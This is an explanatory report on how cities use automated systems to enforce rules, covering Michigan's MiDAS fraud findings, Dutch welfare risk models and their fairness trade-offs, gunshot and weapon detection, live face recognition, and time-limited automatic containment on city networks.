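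Averaging could at most suggest an overpayment. Fraud under Michigan law also required an intentional and material misrepresentation, but MiDAS could not establish intent and relied on a questionnaire. Claimants who used online accounts had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. If no reply came, the program entered a finding of fraud. Claimants who replied and denied giving false information on purpose still got a fraud finding if they ticked "I needed the money" as the reason they thought they were entitled to benefits.

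The programmers had the same problem with "intentional" as with "reasonable", and they solved it by substituting something a computer could test. According to the District Court, one contractor had recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh on claimants and were reluctant to make them. In hindsight, that reluctance helped protect claimants from unfounded fraud findings.

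The penalty was between two and four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380 from Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies among the results.

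The 93% error rate comes from the state's first review, which covered only 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives a fuller count, covering 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The program alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The program had referred the other 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

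Human involvement did not necessarily halve the error rate, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and staff could make fraud findings with the same decision trees as the program. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim release from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers cases with some staff involvement. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among them, so a bad rule can produce wrong findings even when people apply it.

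Even the share of automated decisions is uncertain. The final review implies 64%, but the agency had earlier estimated that only about 14.8% of findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication". Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. Staff sometimes only clicked to confirm that no reply had arrived, and under a strict definition of automation those cases would count as involving a human.

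The agency said that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The state could fairly have asked for those overpayments back, but it could not justify accusing the claimants of fraud and charging them a penalty of up to four times the sum.

### Bus-lane tickets in New York

The roughly 3,800 wrong bus-lane tickets in New York had more than one cause. According to OPB, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, attributed about 800 to a programming error by its supplier, Hayden AI. Tickets that resulted from an incorrect map of the kerb were errors of fact.

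In the other 3,000 or so cases, the system sent fines when it should have sent warnings, because the cameras on those routes were still in a 60-day warning period. Many of these drivers may really have blocked a bus lane. The MTA said it normally uses the warning period to find and fix such glitches.

The city's transport department says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras record, more than 40,000 a day, but it would not explain how reviewers had missed the errors, according to Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras*. Reviewers may have missed that tickets from the warning period were premature because they saw only the photographs, and a car in a bus lane looks the same whether or not fines have started.

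The MTA cancelled the tickets and promised refunds. This was much easier to put right than Robodebt because nobody disputed the rule and the authority could list every ticket from the wrong dates. The programme has continued to grow, and *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (MTA, 2026) gives a total of 62 routes, with fines that start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat offenders. A wrong ticket can therefore increase the fine on the next correct one, so a city that cancels a ticket must also correct the driver's violation count.

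### Language models that read the rules

Language models seem to let a city skip the encoding. The city could give a model the bylaw and a document, and ask whether the document complies. New York tried a simpler version in October 2023, when it launched the MyCity chatbot to tell business owners what the city's rules required.

Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the bot in 2024. It told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, all of which are illegal in New York. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the bot online, according to the Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024).

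The MyCity chatbot's legal errors were dangerous, even though the usual test would class it as low-risk because it issued no fines. A shopkeeper who followed its advice could later face a penalty from a city inspector. The city improved some answers and warned users not to treat them as legal advice, which left little reason to ask the chatbot about legal duties. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget cuts. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) records that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

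The 2024 tests are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. Developers also use these models differently now. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that look up the current regulation before answering, instead of relying on the model's training. In some, one model plans the check, another carries it out and a third verifies the result. Others check that a rule applies to the place and date in question, the step that failed in Australia's benefit cancellations. The survey covers tools for privacy law, money laundering and corporate due diligence, among other fields.

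These designs address the faults that MyCity had, but the survey only describes how developers build compliance tools and gives no error rates that a city could use to predict wrong findings. Liu and colleagues also report research in which models had trouble applying legal rules reliably without extra structure or checks. Much of that research dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better, and a city can test them on its own old files.

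How a city uses the model may matter as much as its accuracy. If the model judges each application separately, it may treat two identical ones differently, and staff would have to check its reasoning each time. If it instead helps draft the code for a rule, lawyers can correct the draft once and test it, and the program will then apply the rule the same way to everyone. Liu and colleagues describe a related approach in which developers turn statutes into formal logic and a separate program checks the conclusions.

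A model can also extract facts from a document while ordinary code applies the rule. Given a 90-page building application, the model could find the stated corridor width and cite the page. A simple program would then compare the width with the legal minimum, and an official who doubted the figure could check the cited page.

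## Predicting who is breaking the rules

A program that compares a corridor's width with the legal minimum checks a fact about one building. Cities also use software to decide whom to check, before anyone has found evidence against them.

Suppose a city charges Dorina, a market trader, a fee based on her takings. One program compares the takings she declared with her card terminal records and finds a gap of 3,000 euros. Another gives her a risk score of 0.7 because she is new to the market, has changed pitch twice and sells hot food, and many traders like that have under-declared in the past. Dorina might explain the gap by showing that she refunded a cancelled catering order, but she can't rebut the score that way, because the facts behind it are true and it would be just as high if her accounts were perfect.

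Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes the same distinction. If an employee and an employer report different wages, the tax office has a legitimate reason to ask for documents. Calculating how likely someone is to be breaking the rules from how similar people behaved is risk profiling, which Amnesty wants governments to ban in law enforcement, migration and social security. A technique's name doesn't always show which of the two it is. Banks use "anomaly detection" to compare a card payment with the same customer's usual payments, while welfare agencies use it to compare households with an administrative norm, so an unusual living arrangement can count as a sign of fraud.

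### How a risk model is built

Engineers label each past inspection, for example as "under-declared" or "correct", and choose the features, the facts about each trader that the model may use. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until the scores for the past cases match their labels as closely as possible. The city then scores and ranks its current traders. It may inspect everyone above a fixed cut-off, or only the top 200 if it has staff for 200 inspections. In simpler systems, officials choose the risk factors and assign the points themselves.

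Much of the trouble comes from the labels, because a city wants to predict violations but only has records of those that somebody looked for and found.

Suppose two districts have 1,000 shops each, and 10% of the shops in each district break the rules. Last year the city inspected 400 shops in Eastside and 100 in Westside, picked at random within each district, and found 40 violators in Eastside and 10 in Westside. A model that treats every uninspected shop as compliant will put the violation rate at 4% in Eastside and 1% in Westside. If the city can make 500 inspections this year and follows these estimates, it may make them all in Eastside, where it will find about 50 violators. The next model will then learn from a year in which every known violator was in Eastside.

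An analyst can fix this mistake by counting violations per inspection, which gives 10% in both districts. That correction fails if Eastside inspectors wrote up faults that Westside inspectors let pass, or if the city inspected Westside shops only after a complaint. The old records don't show what inspectors overlooked, so the city would need new inspections to find out.

### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court (2020) described how it worked. Municipalities and national agencies pooled their records, which could cover 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, housing and education. A processing agency replaced the names with codes and checked the data against a list of risk indicators. Each indicator carried points, with more for less probable circumstances.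 If a person's total passed a cut-off, analysts at the labour inspectorate looked at the case and decided whether it deserved an investigation.

The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link data to fight it. It didn't require proof in advance that SyRI worked. But it held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody could verify how the system chose people. The government had kept the indicators and the model secret. The court also found that the analysts' review was not enough of a safeguard, partly because the government hadn't disclosed how the analysts made their selection either.

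The people who sued also argued that using SyRI only in "problem districts", as the government had done, was bound to turn up more irregularities there and confirm the districts' reputation. The court found a risk that the system was linking people to fraud because of low income or a migration background, and no way to check whether that risk was under control. It didn't find that SyRI discriminated, or that choosing such districts was always disproportionate.

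### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority had been using a different model since 2013 to find incorrect applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that developers built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score. One of several dozen risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government argued that a yes-or-no question about citizenship didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but the answer still affected the score.

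The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who got no explanation of the score. When the model selected a family, the authority immediately suspended their payments, so they had already lost the money by the time an official examined their case.

The consequences were much harsher than a score for "incorrect" could justify. If a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid. If an official had labelled someone a fraudster and the debt was more than €3,000, the authority found intent or gross negligence by default, which barred the family from repaying in instalments. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some lost their homes, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The country's privacy regulator later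 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of data on applicants' dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only one cause of this. The authority had to recover enough money to pay for its own fraud detection, and its officials also profiled people without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

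### Two measures of fairness

Rotterdam used a risk model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found in 2023 that it was biased against groups including women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, and the city suspended it. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

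To run such a test, a city has to decide what "disproportionately" means, and there are several reasonable answers. Two of the most common are:

- **Equal false positive rates.** Among people who did nothing wrong, the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal precision.** Among the people the model flags, the same share of each group really broke the rule.

Innocent traders have good reason to want equal false positive rates across groups, so that their group doesn't make them more likely to face a pointless inspection. Equal precision means that a flag is equally strong evidence of a violation in every group. Both seem like minimum requirements, but a model usually can't meet both if one group breaks the rule more often than the other.

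Suppose a model checks two markets with 100 stalls each. In North Market, 50 stalls break a rule, and in South Market, 20 do. The model catches 80% of violators in both.

| | North Market | South Market |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls that break the rule | 50 | 20 |
| Violators flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Innocent stalls flagged | 5 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Precision | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

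The false positive rates are equal, but a flag in South Market is much more likely to be wrong. To raise precision there to 89% and still catch 16 violators, the model could flag no more than 2 innocent stalls, a false positive rate of 2.5%. Innocent traders in North Market would then be four times as likely to get a pointless inspection as those in South Market.

The city could make both measures equal across the two markets by catching only 10 of the 50 violators in North Market. Precision would then be 67% in both markets, and the system would flag 10% of innocent traders in each. But a violator in South Market would be four times as likely to be caught as one in North Market. When base rates differ, an imperfect model has to treat the groups unequally in some respect, and engineers can't settle which inequality is acceptable.

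The table also depends on the city knowing how many stalls break the rule. If the city got the figures of 50 and 20 from uneven enforcement, a model could pass either test and still be unfair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned of the childcare benefits model. Smart Check would screen new welfare applications for likely serious errors, a job caseworkers did by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

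Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The engineers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the case deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

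The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Nationality wasn't among its features, but other features can carry much of the same information.

Figures obtained by Lighthouse Reports show that which group the model seems to disadvantage depends on the measure. The false positive rate was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants. But its precision was 67% for non-Dutch applicants and 60% for Dutch ones, so a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Both differences can exist because the base rates differed. The published figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved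 investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

Amsterdam used a third measure, the share of everyone in a group, guilty or innocent, who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the bias, engineers changed how much each old case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap on the city's measure nearly disappeared, but the gap in precision grew, as did a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tested for.

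In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

A plausible explanation for the excess flags is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If about 7% of people deserved investigation, a score at the cut-off of 0.56 meant a probability of only about 9% that a person did, using Elkan's formula for adjusting scores to a new base rate. A higher cut-off would have reduced the excess. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. Some of it could be chance, since 1,600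 applications contain few wrongly flagged people in each group, and the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those in the older data.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot met its chosen metrics but ended because of the council's concerns. Groot Wassink's explanation and the figures the city gave to journalists both make that account hard to believe. The algorithm register, last updated in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

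In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to drop the project. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and spent about €500,000 on development, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

But the process was still biased after the pilot ended. While testing the model, Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center journalists that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, with its own bias.

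### Inspecting someone because of a score

Berkers's point supports a common defence of risk scores. A city can't inspect everyone, so it has to select people, and a score only guides that selection. An inspector still has to find a violation before anything happens to the person. Software may well be fairer than an official's hunch, and it is certainly easier to test.

Part of this defence depends on what an inspection involves. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, while the applicants wait for money they need. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In the childcare scandal, the Dutch tax authority stopped payments as soon as the model selected a family, so the score led to more than an inspection. Inspectors may also look harder for a violation when they know a person has a high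 score.

Random selection, the alternative, gives everyone the same chance of an inspection, but it means inspecting more innocent people. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a city has to check about 1,000 at random to find 30 fraudulent ones, and the other 970 applicants will have done nothing wrong. If one in ten of a model's flags is right, the city can find 30 with only 300 checks, 270 of them on innocent people.

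Denmark used an algorithm called "Model Abroad" to look for people who had moved abroad and kept their benefits. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's finding that 90% of the resulting cases were not fraud. The model may still have done better than random checks, depending on how common such fraud is. A stronger objection is that it used people's nationality. Even if it reduced the total number of needless investigations, foreigners would face a disproportionate share of them, and the same people could be flagged again every year.

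A city can combine the two methods by choosing some inspections at random, say one in ten. Random inspections show how many violations the model misses among people with low scores. They also provide new labels that don't depend on where inspectors used to look, although they can't correct for an inspector who is stricter in one district than in another.

Officials' choices need the same bias tests as software. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it wanted a baseline for its model, and few governments seem to have checked theirs. Test results can also be hard to interpret, even for software. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scores almost a million claims a year for advance payments of Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. According to Computer Weekly, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents that it says show consistent, statistically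 significant bias. With that many claims, however, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more.

The Dutch tax authority is still in dispute with the privacy regulator, years after the childcare scandal. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes the regulator's investigation of algorithms the authority uses for tasks such as checking tax returns. The regulator found that the authority had not substantiated half of them. The authority considers calling them unlawful an exaggeration, because the regulator only "questions" in its letter whether they comply with data protection law.

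### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

Prediction has a better record with restaurants. Chicago's health department inspects thousands of food businesses, and in 2014 the city tested a model that ranked them by how likely they were to have a critical violation, the kind that can make customers ill, so that inspectors could visit the likeliest first. The data it used included past violations, the time since the last inspection and recent complaints about rubbish nearby. For two months inspectors kept to their usual order, and analysts compared it with the model's. Had inspectors followed the model's order, they would have found critical violations about a week earlier on average.

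Chicago published the code and data, and outside researchers later found a flaw. Because some inspectors record far more violations than others, the model also took into account which inspector would make the visit. This moved some restaurants up the queue because they were due a strict inspector, and some neighbourhoods gained more from the earlier inspections than others. The test also couldn't show whether fewer people would fall ill.

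Even so, using a risk score to schedule restaurant inspections is much safer than using one to screen welfare applicants. The department inspects these restaurants anyway, so a wrong score only means that an inspector comes a few days early or late. The inspector can then measure the fridge temperature, whatever the model predicted. A city can let software set the order of inspections without a person approving each position, provided that every restaurant is eventually inspected. The same ranking would be very hard to defend if a high score closed the kitchen until the inspector arrived.

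## Detecting threats and responding to them

Cities use software to watch for threats such as shootings and intrusions into their networks as they happen, because these leave much less time to act than a restaurant inspection, which can usually wait a few days. Some cities also let the software respond.

Handling a threat takes three steps: detection, which produces an alert; verification, which establishes whether the threat is real; and response, such as sending a patrol or disconnecting a computer.

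| System | Detection | Verification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot sensors | Microphones and software | Staff listen to the recording | Police go to the place |
| Weapon-detecting cameras | Image-recognition software | Safety staff look at the image | Police go to the place |
| Live face recognition | Face-matching software | Officers compare two pictures | Officers stop the person or let them pass |
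| Network security | Software that looks for suspicious activity | An analyst, often after the response | Software cuts off a machine or an account |

A person normally decides whether to respond to a physical threat, because a wrong response can end with an officer pointing a gun at someone. On networks, software often responds first, because an intruder can do damage in minutes and a computer disconnected by mistake is easy to reconnect.

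### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 340 metres further from a shot picks it up a second later. Software uses these differences to calculate where the noise came from. A person or software then has to tell a gun from a firework or a backfiring car.

*OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts that reviewers had confirmed as probable gunshots and the city had passed to police. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%. About 8,300 alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the figure to 10.9%.

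Some of those nine in ten alerts may still have been correct, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, with no witness and no cartridge case left behind. The inspector general's office said it was studying the system's operational value, not its accuracy. The results on operational value were poor for a system with a three-year contract worth $33 million. Only 2.1% of the alerts matched a documented stop, although the office found another 1,366 stops that might have followed an alert and said that bad police records could partly explain the low figure.

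The alerts also affected people who weren't linked to any particular alert. Some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area, including unconfirmed ones, as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. A city that uses these microphones should record what officers find after each alert, and shouldn't let them count alerts that led to nothing as evidence against a passer-by.

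### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County, Maryland, connected more than 7,000 school cameras to Omnilert, a system that scans for objects shaped like firearms. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. The state's inspector general for education concluded that his hand movement, not the bag, had set off the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner.

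Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and by 7.06 reviewers had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7.17 the school's principal reported it anyway to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7.23. Police then handcuffed Allen at gunpoint, AFRO reported.

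The software made a mistake, and human reviewers caught it within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, because a response could start without going through the reviewers. Principals and other administrators received the alerts "for awareness purposes", along with any cancellations. The school system doesn't say whether the principal had seen this cancellation. By the time the alert reached the patrol, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention of the reviewers' conclusion and no hint that it had started with a camera.

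The school system promised to remind staff of the procedure in their annual training. It could also stop sending unverified alerts to people who don't verify them, and ask police dispatchers to check an alert's current status before they send anyone. Neither change would delay a response much. Police took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report, so reviewers could check an image while a patrol was on its way, as long as a cancellation could reach the officers in the car.

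### Video analysis at the Paris Olympics

Before the 2024 Olympics, France passed a law that allowed software to analyse security video in real time at large events. The software looked for situations such as abandoned bags, crowding and people on railway tracks, but it couldn't identify anyone. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes tried it.

RATP had the most careful process for verifying alerts. Staff in a separate room looked at each alert, in pairs if they were unsure, and checked neighbouring cameras. If they thought the problem might be real, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send someone. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), gives RATP's results during the Olympics.

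| Situation | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts of practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in forbidden areas | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Dense crowds | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 |

Precision was a respectable 79% for forbidden areas and 88% for crowds, but only 14 of the 1,569 correct alerts were useful to the people who had to respond. For example, the software may correctly detect someone on the tracks who is a maintenance worker. SNCF had the same problem with abandoned objects. Of the 102 that the software detected correctly, 81 were cleaning equipment. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, notably homeless people, for abandoned objects.

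Cannes tested the technology at its film festival in May 2024, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute for the one officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and none required sending anyone to the scene. The software mistook outstretched arms and people scratching their noses for guns, and it missed some of the pistols that police officers were wearing. Better camera positions and settings had improved the results by the Christmas market, where officers went out to check one alert and found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a funfair stall.

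Nobody knows how many events the software missed. To find out, someone has to watch the same video or stage events, and the operators rarely watched the video. The committee would have liked staff to test the software by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area to see whether it raised an alert. Without such tests, a city can make its figures look better just by raising the alert threshold. RATP set the speed threshold for dangerous crowd movement so high that it recorded no alerts of that kind during the Games, correct or false.

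The committee judged the system's practical value limited but real. It attributed the low number of interventions partly to the exceptional police presence, which left little for the cameras to add. The software was more useful at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where patrols on bicycles covered a large, empty island and a drone could check an alert. SNCF didn't use it in stations where staff couldn't reach the tracks in time to act on an alert. The French Sénat found the results too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the technology, and saw reasons to extend the trial. That conclusion is fair for intrusion alerts, but for guns and fires the results already rule out responding before a person has checked the alert.

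### Live face recognition

Live face recognition looks for particular people instead of situations. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's police use it. A camera films people in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The system deletes the numbers if no comparison reaches a preset score. Otherwise, officers look at the two pictures and decide what to do.

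Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. The system raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, and the trial led to 122 arrests. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) compares this with 3.08%, which is nine divided by the number of alerts. About 97% of the alerts were therefore correct. That precision is very high for a system that looks for something rare, and it was possible because the software wrongly flagged only about one face in 153,000.

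A system with the same error rate can perform much worse in another place. In a pilot at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At the Australian rate, that many faces would produce about two false alerts, so the software wasn't unusually inaccurate. It produced no correct alerts either because nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or because the software missed them, and the published figures can't show which.

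London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with live face recognition in the year to September 2025, and had ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people were Black, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are very few, but even if half of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. The make-up of the watchlist and the choice of neighbourhoods could also explain some of the imbalance. The Metropolitan Police later reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year.

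Neither force arrested anyone because of a false alert, so the officers' checks seem to prevent the worst outcome, but they are less effective at preventing stops. In London, officers let four of the ten falsely flagged people pass. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that each of the nine false alerts in Western Australia led to an encounter with police.

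Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers strongly doubted the match, but they still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the police to court over a later version of the policy and lost in April 2026. The policy allows live face recognition in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and infrastructure, and where the police have specific intelligence that someone they are looking for will be present. Judges Holgate and Farbey held that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and authorisation, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The claimants hadn't argued that the scanning was disproportionate,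 so the court didn't decide whether the arrests justify scanning millions of people.

Haste can't fully explain weak verification, because it also occurs when police run face searches after a crime, for example on a still from a security camera, and have more time to check. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

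### Automatic containment on networks

Security software finds intruders in two main ways. It can compare activity with a list of known attacks, which works well except against new ones. Or it can use anomaly detection, which means learning what is normal and flagging departures from it, such as Dorina's login from her brother's phone. A payroll clerk's computer might contact five other machines on a typical day. If it contacts 400 at three in the morning, an intruder may be exploring the network, or the IT department may have installed a new backup program.

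Containment means limiting what a suspected intruder can reach before anyone has confirmed the intrusion. Software can do this automatically in several ways, each affecting different people.

- **Blocking an address.** The city's systems refuse all traffic from one internet address. A whole library or office may share that address, and the attacker can often switch to another.
- **Isolating a machine.** The computer loses every connection except the one that the security team uses to examine it. Any service that runs on it stops, but its memory survives for the investigation, which it wouldn't if someone pulled the plug.
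- **Suspending an account.** The system ends the user's current sessions and refuses new logins. On a joined platform, one login may be the only way into everything from parking permits to benefit claims.

Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a resident's username can lock that resident out by deliberately entering five wrong passwords.

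### The argument from speed

Supporters of automatic defence argue that attackers can now use AI that works faster than any security team. If an intruder can take over a network in minutes, a response that depends on an analyst logging in will come too late.

Recent tests support the first part of this. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated company network attack designed by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. It finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, starting with access to the network and facing no active defenders or defensive tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to complete a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours, according to Digital Today. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months,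 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that this newer OpenAI model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top difficulty class.

Nobody was defending the simulated network in AISI's test, so it can't show whether automatic isolation would have stopped the attack. Still, at these speeds it would be unwise to assume an analyst will respond in time. Without an automatic response, a city with no security staff on duty at night may not respond until morning.

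The speed of an attack is a reason to act before a person has checked. Once a person has had time to check, it is no longer a reason to leave the action in place.

### Ten minutes for a server, a week for a resident

Suppose an alert concerns the server behind the city's permit website, and one in 20 such alerts is correct. If the alert is false, isolating the server for ten minutes while an analyst investigates costs about 500 euros in lost work. If the alert is real, leaving the intruder alone for those ten minutes could cost 200,000 euros. By Elkan's cost rule, isolation is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 500/200,500, or about 0.25%. The chance here is 5%, so isolating the server is worthwhile even though most such alerts are false.

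The risks of automatic isolation are different for the server that dispatches ambulances, because ten minutes without it could kill someone. The city should therefore decide in advance which machines its software may never isolate without a person's approval.

Now suppose an equally unreliable alert about a resident's account leads the software to lock the resident out of every city service. A thief in the account could divert one benefit payment of 1,200 euros. With a 5% chance that there is a thief, the lock prevents an expected loss of 60 euros. If the alert is false, the lock costs the resident perhaps 40 euros a day in trips to city offices and missed appointments. The chance of a false alert is 95%, so the expected cost is 38 euros a day, which adds up to more than 60 euros before the end of the second day. The cost can also jump, for example if Dorina's deadline for objecting to her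 fine passes during the lock.

The lock is also far broader than it needs to be. The thief wants the payment, so the software could freeze the change of bank details and leave the rest of the account open. If that costs an innocent resident one euro a day, it would take about two months for the expected harm to reach 60 euros. (All these costs are invented, and a city would have to estimate its own.)

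Every automatic action therefore needs a time limit, and extending it should require new evidence beyond the alert that started it. On the server, this might be a program nobody installed or an administrator account nobody created. For the resident, it might be three other accounts that switched to the same bank number that afternoon. Evidence can also end the action early, as when the analyst finds the new backup program, or when Dorina confirms the change from her own phone or shows her identity card at a counter. If a ten-minute isolation keeps renewing itself until morning, the city should count it as an overnight shutdown when it works out the costs.

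An attacker could wait for the time limit to run out. This is a serious problem for servers, which the city can address by having an analyst on call, or by keeping a machine isolated overnight if nobody needs it before eight. The problem is much less serious for residents' accounts, because the freeze on new bank details can stay in place after the lock ends. If nobody checks alerts at weekends, the city's software should freeze the bank details on Saturday and leave the objection form open.

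## Verifying who someone is

The freeze on Dorina's bank details ends when she proves that she is Dorina. Residents have to give such proof all the time on a joined platform. Identity also matters for fines, because even a well-founded fine is wrong if it goes to the wrong person.

Identity proofing establishes, usually once, that a person is who they claim to be. Authentication checks that whoever uses the account later is the same person. Dorina went through proofing when she applied for her permit, and she authenticates each time she logs in. If an impostor opened the account, authentication can work correctly at every login and still let the impostor in.

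Face recognition can help with both. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single picture to check whether the person is Dorina. One-to-many identification searches a database to find out who someone is. Police do this when they scan a crowd for people on a watchlist, and a city might do it to check whether a new applicant already has an account under another name.

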